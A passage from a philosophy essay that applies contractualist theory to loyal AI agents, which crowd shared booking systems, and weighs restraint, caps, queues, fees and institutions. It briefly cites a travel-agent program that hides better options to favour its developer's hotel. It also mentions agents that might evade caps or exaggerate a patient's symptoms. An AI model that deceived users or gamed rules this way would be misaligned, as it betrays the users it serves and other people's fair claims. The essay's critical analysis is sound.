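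One reason for a stricter standard for agents is that a strong agent can compete in all 500 booking services at once, every day, so a user with a weak agent can't escape the disadvantage by switching services. A good lawyer can attend only one hearing at a time, which limits the advantage she gives her client.

What is being shared out also matters. An auction is supposed to favour people who pay more, so a bidder who loses to a richer one has no special complaint about it. A public clinic is supposed to see people according to need, or at least in the order they ask. If it sees patients with better agents sooner, the price of a patient's software helps to decide when she sees a doctor. That is much closer to the rule about the lawn, because the clinic is favouring people for a reason unrelated to its purpose.

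The winners could answer that agents have made things fairer than before. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary people help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. A user with a weak agent may well do better than she did when she had to telephone the clinic herself. But contractualists compare a principle with its alternatives, not with the past, so she can still object to unequal treatment if the office could easily treat everyone equally.

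One alternative is *universal basic agency*, which Sharp and colleagues describe as a promising idea. It treats access to an agent as what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever else they want out of life. Everyone would be entitled to a useful agent, though some people could still have stronger ones. This would help a great deal with forms and benefit claims, where a competent agent is all anyone needs. It would help much less in a race for cancelled appointments, because an agent that is always one second slower than its rival loses every time, however good it is.

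### Weighing unfairness against an hour

A loser in the booking system now has two objections to the permission. She loses a minute because of it, and it lets the strength of her agent decide her place in a public queue. Under strict pairwise comparison, these objections defeat a winner's complaint only if together they outweigh 60 minutes.

The obvious approach is to treat the unfairness as another burden on the loser, measured in minutes. It would then have to be worth more than 59 minutes. We can check this by asking whether she would wait another 59 minutes for a tennis court to be sure that nobody had unfairly gone ahead of her. Hardly anyone would, so on this approach the winners keep their advantage.

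But this way of measuring unfairness can't be right in general. Suppose the office made every Black user wait an extra minute so that 100 white users could save an hour each. Any Black user could reasonably reject that rule, and it would be absurd to ask first how many minutes she would give up to be rid of it. So her complaint about unequal treatment can defeat a complaint about losing an hour, even though she loses only a minute. Its strength comes mainly from the reason for the unequal treatment and what that reason implies about her.

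Having a weaker agent is not much like being a victim of racism, because an office that lets strong agents win doesn't regard anyone as inferior and may not even know who the winners are. At worst it is indifferent, although its indifference is harder to excuse once somebody has shown it that the same 100 people win every time. The complaint is probably strong enough to outweigh an hour's convenience at a clinic, where getting in first because of better software defeats the point of the queue, but probably not at a tennis club. Scanlon gives no scale for these judgments, and someone who ranked the complaints differently wouldn't be making an obvious mistake.

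A loser might do better to weaken the winner's complaint than to strengthen her own. Nobody would want the permission if chance picked the winners, so the winner can say only that she has good reason to want it, not that people in general do.

That makes her case look worse, but she would still lose an hour under a ban, and the neighbour who lives next to the clinic has the same kind of advantage. The argument helps the losers only if the office has some reason to let people benefit from living nearby but not from having strong agents.

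A ban also takes an hour from each of 100 people, and critics of equality often object to taking things from some people when nobody else gains much. The objection is stronger for the lawn, where a rule that keeps everyone off gives nothing to the people it satisfies. In the booking system, each loser at least gets her minute back. Her complaint about unfairness can then support the claim she already has to that minute, which may be easier to accept than a claim that rests on unfairness alone.

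### Whether the argument is circular

If someone can reject a principle because it is unfair, Scanlon's test may seem redundant, since we have to know what is unfair before we apply the test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that "because it is unfair" is a conclusion, so it can't be one of the complaints that go into the test. Each complaint instead describes how the principle treats a particular person, for example by giving weight to her race. Whether the principle is unfair overall depends on how that complaint compares with other people's complaints about the alternatives.

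In the booking system, then, a loser can complain that the price of a stranger's software put her further back in the queue. That alone doesn't establish that she was wronged, because there may be a good reason for the stranger's advantage. Suppose the 100 winners are blind, and have especially strong agents because the booking website is almost unusable for them without one. The agents still take a minute from everyone else, and the same people still win every time, but most losers would probably withdraw their complaint on learning the reason. The test can reach this result only by considering both sides' reasons.

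This answers only part of the objection. The entry says that the racist rule gives weight to an "inappropriate" distinction, which is already a judgment. Contractualists can reply that the judgment is about reasons, not wrongness. Someone's skin colour is no reason for her to see a doctor sooner, and we can know that before working out what anyone owes her.

Money is a harder case. Some people think that paying more is a good reason for getting a faster service, and others think that it has no place in a public clinic. Both groups could apply the test carefully and still disagree about the strong agents, because they started with different views about what the clinic is for. The argument can't settle that dispute, but it isn't circular. It would become circular if the losers ignored the winner's hour by claiming that she had no right to it, since the test is meant to decide whether she does.

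### A contest between equals

Both complaints disappear if all agents are equally strong and none holds back. Free riders then have no restraint to exploit, and nobody can complain that someone else had a better representative.

In the 1998 book, Scanlon considers two shipwreck survivors with one life jacket. It seems unreasonable either to let one take the jacket from the other by force or to forbid it, since forbidding it would require both to drown voluntarily. He suggests that nobody may be able to reject a principle that lets each struggle for the jacket, because the principle gives both the same permission. Loyal agents with equal abilities are in a similar position, though usually with much less at stake. A principal who loses a fair contest for a hotel room can't complain that the permission favoured the winner.

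If the contest takes several minutes from everybody, each user can still object to her own total loss. But if it takes only a few seconds, or if the winners gain much more than any loser loses, appealing to fairness doesn't strengthen her complaint, so the agents could waste years of other people's time in total without treating anybody unfairly.

Making access more equal can increase the waste. In Tullock's raffle, suppose that only ten of 100 people have agents that can enter a contest for a $1,000 prize. They spend $90 each, or $900 in total, and each comes out $10 ahead on average. The other 90 get nothing and can complain that they never had a chance. If all 100 people then get equally good agents, each spends $9.90 and total spending rises to $990. The 90 newcomers can no longer complain about unequal access, but each comes out only ten cents ahead on average.

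## Rules that could replace unrestricted loyalty

When every agent makes the extra move, each user loses five minutes. A user can reasonably reject a principle that permits this move only if some other principle would leave nobody with a stronger complaint than hers. So far the alternative has been a ban that everyone obeys and that burdens nobody. Real rules need somebody to apply them, some people will break them, and every rule burdens someone.

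At least five rules could replace unrestricted loyalty. Agents could weigh everybody's interests equally, or they could hold back when doing so might help prevent a likely harm. The booking office could set a cap or run a queue, or it could charge users for the delay they cause and share out the money. Or the main duty could be the political one of supporting institutions that make such rules.

### An agent that weighs everyone equally

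An impartial agent would not make the extra move, because it takes more time from other people than it saves the principal. Impartiality becomes a problem when the principal has more at stake. Suppose she is in pain, and her agent could get her seen two and a half hours sooner by delaying each of a million other users by one second. Those delays add up to about 278 hours. Even if an hour of her pain counted for a hundred hours of waiting, an agent that added up the seconds would refuse to delay the others, so her own agent would leave her in Jones's position.

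The agent could instead compare its principal with one stranger at a time and give up her appointment if any of them needed it more. That might be the right result in a clinic, but the agent knows a lot about its principal and almost nothing about the other 999,999 users. The clinic can sort patients by need much better than their agents can.

The principal can also complain that she can't check what an impartial agent does. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine a travel agent program that books a hotel affiliated with its developer and never mentions cheaper, better-reviewed ones. The user doesn't see the options it passed over, and her loss is usually too small to be worth a lawsuit, so they doubt that private suits alone would stop the practice. If agents were free to sacrifice their principals for strangers, this kind of cheating would be even harder to detect. A user who missed out on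 a medical appointment could not tell whether her agent had given it up for a sicker patient or for one of the developer's business partners.

These complaints are strong and recur in every task she delegates. But they support loyalty only within limits that other rules set, as when a lawyer who is completely loyal to her client still waits her turn in court.

Anthropic takes a middle position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., January 2026), which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude is supposed to act for its principals but also give weight to other people's interests. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

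The comparison is less helpful where nobody has written a code, as with extra moves. Claude then has to use its judgment, and Anthropic lists factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves. One is how many people the harm affects, so this is not an individualist test. Another is how much difference Claude's action makes, which is little when a user asks for information that is freely available. In an overloaded booking system, the first factor gives the harm more weight because it affects a million people, but the second reduces that weight because one agent's restraint would help none of them.

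Anthropic also discusses scale, mainly in connection with honesty and opinions. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and Anthropic wants to avoid making everyone think alike. Scale matters in the same way when many agents send requests to a booking system.

### The lake with three chemicals

A more modest rule would leave agents loyal but have them hold back in certain cases. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, works out when people should do this. An *essentially aggregative harm* comes from many acts that nobody has coordinated, and it is worse than the sum of the wrongful harm in each act. Kahn distinguishes three kinds:

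- In a *threshold* case, acts add to some quantity that does harm once it passes a certain level. Greenhouse gases may do this at several tipping points.
- In an *insignificant difference* case, there is no such level. Each act changes too little to matter morally, but many together matter a great deal. No single affluent newcomer prices the old residents out of a neighbourhood, for instance.
- In a *compound* case, different kinds of act do harm in combination. Kahn borrows Iris Marion Young's example of working-class single mothers in American cities, who risk homelessness because of zoning decisions, landlords' policies, government rules and common attitudes.

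One possible rule would ban any kind of act whose effects sometimes add up to harm. Affluent people could then never rent in a working-class area, even if no other affluent people were moving there. Kahn thinks people who lost such choices could reasonably reject the ban if a milder rule would protect everyone about as well.

She gets a milder rule from Nefsky's account of how an act can help without making a difference. People should refrain from an act when the harm is likely but still avoidable, and when such restraint could help to avoid it. Someone who knows that nobody else is coming may therefore walk through a fragile wilderness, even though thousands of walkers would destroy it. People may also go ahead if the harm is certain to happen whatever they and others in their position do.

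Parfit's theory seems to require less than Nefsky's, because only the smallest group that could prevent the harm has to refrain. Kahn compares the two with an example in which twenty people release chemical A into a lake, thirty release B and forty release C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any amount of all three together produces a gas that kills six people. On Parfit's view, only the twenty who release A act wrongly, whereas on Nefsky's, all ninety should refrain as long as the outcome is still open.

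Parfit's rule spares seventy people the inconvenience, but Kahn still prefers Nefsky's. Under Parfit's rule, the gas forms if even one of the twenty releases chemical A. Suppose each person has a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of the others. Parfit's rule prevents the deaths only 36 percent of the time. Nefsky's prevents them 56 percent of the time, because it works if everyone in any one of the three groups complies. If the chance of complying is 99 percent, the figures are 82 and 98 percent.

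Kahn also finds Parfit's rule unfair. The people who release A have done nothing worse than the others, but they bear the whole burden only because there are fewer of them. In an insignificant difference case, there is also no smallest group, so nobody can tell who has to refrain.

Kahn compares sets of duties by how fair they are and how much good they do, and leaves open how to balance the two. She doesn't assume the individualist restriction, but her conclusion about the lake still holds if we impose it, because each of the six people could die. The restriction even makes the conclusion easier to defend, because if every polluter would lose the same amount by refraining, the strongest complaint against restraint is equally strong whether twenty people have to refrain or ninety.

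The restriction matters when nobody faces serious harm. Kahn's duties apply only to significant harm, and she doesn't rule out that a harm could be significant because many people share it. Under the restriction, people can demand restraint only if at least one of them faces a burden at least as heavy as the burden of restraint. A tenant who has to leave her neighbourhood could object to the newcomers. So could someone who has heard the same thoughtless joke a hundred times, because all hundred occasions are part of her life. But users who each lose a minute to the 100 strong agents could not demand restraint under strict pairwise comparison.

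### When only some agents hold back

Kahn assesses a rule by what would happen if most people followed it but some didn't. This makes a large difference in the booking system. If a share p of the million agents give up the extra move, each user saves about 15p minutes of delay, but a principal whose agent holds back also gives up her own 10 minutes. The effect on a principal, compared with a free-for-all, is then

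15p − 10 minutes if her agent holds back, and 15p minutes if it doesn't

| Agents that hold back | Principals whose agents hold back | Principals whose agents don't |
|---|---|---|
| One | lose 10 minutes | save 0.9 milliseconds |
| 10 percent | lose 8.5 minutes | save 1.5 minutes |
| 50 percent | lose 2.5 minutes | save 7.5 minutes |
| Two-thirds | break even | save 10 minutes |
| 90 percent | save 3.5 minutes | save 13.5 minutes |

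At the high level of compliance Kahn has in mind, even the people who follow the rule are better off than if nobody did. If only half comply, those who do are 2.5 minutes worse off and can object that the rule makes them lose time for other people's convenience.

Under strict pairwise comparison, the strongest complaint against going back to the free-for-all would then come from the people who were breaking the rule, since they would lose the 7.5 minutes they save by breaking it. It would be absurd to keep a rule for their sake. If we disregard their complaint, the rule fails when fewer than two-thirds of the agents comply.

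A rule requiring agents to hold back may still be worth keeping for the sake of people who have no agent. Suppose a few users book by telephone. When no agent holds back, they suffer the full 15 minutes of delay and gain nothing from it. If half the agents hold back, each telephone user saves 7.5 minutes, which outweighs the 2.5 minutes a restrained principal loses. The telephone users' complaint is stronger than the restrained principal's whenever more than a third of the agents comply. Below that level, a principal who would be among the first to hold back can reasonably refuse, at least if only time counts.

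Agents could help their principals past this difficult stage. A principal might instruct her agent to hold back once 700,000 agents, including hers, had promised to do so. If the promises were kept, nobody who joined would be worse off than before. Asking a million people one at a time would be hopeless, but their agents could register the promises in an afternoon. Somebody would have to check that agents kept their promises, because a principal whose agent broke its promise would still gain 10 minutes.

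### A cap or a queue

Restraint can also go too far. The appointment system slows down above 400,000 checks an hour, and a million agents each make one. If all of them have a duty to stop, the rule is reliable because 400,000 can ignore it before anybody suffers. But if nearly all of them obey, the system is barely used while people still need appointments. Limiting the duty to Parfit's smallest group, the 600,000 agents whose restraint is just enough to prevent the slowdown, would use the full capacity. But nothing determines which agents belong to that group, and one extra check would push the system over its limit.

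The booking office can solve this by giving each user one check every three hours and spreading the turns evenly. That makes about 333,000 checks an hour and leaves room for 67,000 more. The strongest complaint would probably come from a patient who urgently needs a cancelled appointment at noon but has to wait until two for her turn. The office could use the spare capacity for people like her. Kahn suggests a similar exemption from her own rule of restraint, in which a city-centre ban on petrol and diesel cars would not apply to people with physical disabilities.

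A waiting list would often work better than a cap. Each patient would give her availability and the urgency of her need once, and the office would offer every cancellation to the next suitable patient. Checking more often would gain nothing, so even completely loyal agents would have no reason to race each other. But a loyal agent would still have a reason to exaggerate its patient's symptoms. An honest patient who moved down the list as a result would have a serious complaint, so the clinic would have to ask for some evidence of need.

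Lee and colleagues suggest caps and priority queues when the agents of well-resourced users keep getting all the appointments. They also warn that agents may find ways around such rules, and that taking turns may work for a few agents but fail when a great many flood the system with messages.

A cap has to apply to each person, not each agent, or people could get around it by running more agents. This is hard to enforce at present because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues explain, an agent normally logs in with its user's own credentials and so looks like the user. They want credentials that show who the user is, who runs the agent and what the agent is allowed to do. A booking office could then count all of one person's agents together. Some people would reasonably object to proving their identity just to reserve a tennis court, so the office should ask for no more information than it needs.

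None of this answers the objection of the 100 winners with much stronger agents. Under strict pairwise comparison, they can reject a queue for the same reason they can reject a ban.

### Charging for delay

The office could also let agents make the extra move if their principals pay for the delay it causes. Economists have recommended charges of this kind since Pigou, whose example of two roads shows how they work.

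In the best assignment, half the drivers take the narrow road, which takes 30 minutes. Each of them adds a total of 30 minutes to the other drivers' trips, so she should pay a toll worth 30 minutes of her time. She then has no reason to switch to the wide road, because its 60-minute trip is no better for her than 30 minutes plus the toll. The traffic therefore stays at the split used as the benchmark for the price of anarchy.

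But the toll alone makes no driver better off, because everyone still bears a burden equivalent to an hour, as in the traffic jam. The only gain is the money collected. If the authority shares it equally, each driver gets back the equivalent of 15 minutes, which lowers her burden to 45 minutes. If the authority keeps it, drivers have no reason of their own to prefer the toll to the jam.

A poor driver has little reason to object to the toll as long as she needs the fast, narrow road no more often than other people do. Suppose the toll is $5, so that everyone gets back $2.50 per trip. She can take the wide road every day and keep the money, or use two days' refunds to pay for the narrow road every other day. The second option leaves her as well off as taking turns would.

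The fee is much harder on someone who is both poor and ill. Suppose the clinic values a minute at 20 cents and charges $3 for the extra move, which adds a total of 15 minutes to other people's waits. On an average day, a tenth of the users pay, so each user gets back 30 cents. A patient with a chronic illness might need to make the move every day, which would cost her about $81 a month after the refund. If she could pay only by going without food, she would have a much stronger complaint against the fee than anyone else had about losing a few minutes. She could ask for an exemption, or for a queue that sorts people by need. At a tennis club, nobody is likely to be in her position, so a fee with a refund may be the best rule.

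### Who should pay

Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, offers a principle that would protect her. Like Scanlon, he relies on individuals' objections, in this case to different ways of sharing the cost of a harm. The principle is that people who contributed to a collective harm should pay for it if they could easily have avoided contributing, paying would not ruin them, and the threat of having to pay would not make them or others too cautious.

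Polluting factories usually meet these conditions. If one factory pours 80 percent of the waste into a river and another pours the rest, they should split the cost in that proportion. But suppose a new supermarket drives local grocers out of business. Their former customers contributed to the harm, but having to consider every grocer's livelihood before buying food would be far too burdensome. Jubb thinks the whole society should share the cost by providing a safety net.

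A principal who makes the extra move to avoid rearranging her lunch is more like the factory owner. The chronically ill patient can't avoid contributing without giving up something important, which makes her more like the grocers' customers. Everyone should share the burden of her extra moves for that reason.

Jubb's view also rules out the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. If the factories pour four times as much waste into a lake as it takes to kill the fish, each could say that the fish would have died without its share. Jubb would still charge each factory for the amount of waste it released, because it could control that amount. Similarly, the owner of one agent in a million could owe a millionth of the cost of overloading the booking system, even if her agent's check made no difference.

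This emphasis on control is a reason to make the developer pay. Many users will never have heard of the extra check, while the developer can turn it off for everyone. The developer would probably pass the cost on in its prices, but then agents that checked less would be cheaper to use. Very high liability could also do harm, though. Jubb points out that if doctors had to pay the full cost of every mistake, they would avoid risky treatments and some patients would suffer. Developers with unlimited liability for delays might stop their agents from booking medical appointments, and the people who relied on those agents could object.

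### Institutions first

Caps and fees need an authority to impose them. Kahn thinks that in most serious cases people's main duty is to help create and maintain such an authority, and that holding back on their own is a temporary measure.

She gives several reasons. A government can divide the work and the costs more efficiently and fairly than an informal norm can. More people will comply, some because they accept the government's authority and others because they fear penalties, and each can be more confident that her effort won't be wasted. A government can also choose one norm when several would work. For example, some principals might have their agents check only in the morning, and others only in even-numbered hours. Either rule could prevent an overload if everybody followed it, but a mixture of the two might not.

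Individuals still need their own duties, because governments often fail to act and depend on people's support. Kahn describes what people owe as *collectivization*, a term she takes from Stephanie Collins. It means working out what kind of authority could prevent the harm, taking steps to establish it, and adjusting to what other people do. Depending on the circumstances, someone might sign a petition, join a political party or help to found a new organisation. Once the authority exists, people should follow its rules and monitor how it uses its power.

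People who would suffer in the meantime could reject a principle that required only this political effort, so Kahn adds the duty of restraint when serious harm is close. The campaigner also has a complaint, because the effort is open-ended and others may leave it to her. Kahn doesn't settle how demanding the duty is, or whether it falls mainly on those who contribute to the harm, those who benefit from it, those best able to organise, or everyone.

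In the booking system, a principal's share could be very small. If it took her 10 minutes to support a cap that saved her five minutes a day, she would get the time back in two days. But she should not have her agent write to the office, because a million letters would take a clerk more than eight working years to read, even at a minute each. A simple vote through the booking system would be better.

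Developers can do more with less sacrifice. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* calls on them and on policymakers to find ways to make large groups of agents work well together, such as technical standards and regulatory agents that monitor the others. Under one possible standard, booking systems would publish their limits in a form that agents read and obey by default. If a developer lobbied against any such standard while telling its users that holding back alone was pointless, it would be failing in the duty Kahn describes and helping to keep individual restraint pointless.

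The individualist restriction does not weaken the case for institutions where everyone is in much the same position, because each user has her own reason to prefer a reliable cap to uncertain restraint. But an institution that burdened a few people heavily might have to exempt those who would lose most.

### Contractualist principles for AI

Several philosophers and AI researchers have proposed contractualist ways to choose the rules that AI systems follow. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling criticise the common aims of making AI follow human intentions and making it "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved, and that both have the wrong kind of justification. They propose instead that AI systems follow principles that result from suitable processes and meet a standard of public justification.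 These principles could vary with context, so an agent might compete freely at an auction but wait its turn at a clinic.

This approach fits diffuse harm well because a user who approves what an agent does on her behalf can't consent for the million strangers it delays.

An agent also can't work through Scanlon's test every time it checks for an appointment. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) starts from a similar difficulty, that people and AI systems have to handle complex social situations with limited resources. To save effort, people could compare the complaints in advance and give agents a simple rule, such as one check every three hours. An agent would then need to think harder only in unusual cases, for example if its principal suddenly became very ill.

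In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version of this theory centred on impartial deliberation. The agents themselves need not be impartial, because people could choose the rules of a booking system impartially and let each agent do its best for its principal within them. This would avoid the patient's complaint about an agent that gave up her appointment to save strangers a second each. But impartial people could disagree about whether to save 100 people an hour or a million people a minute.
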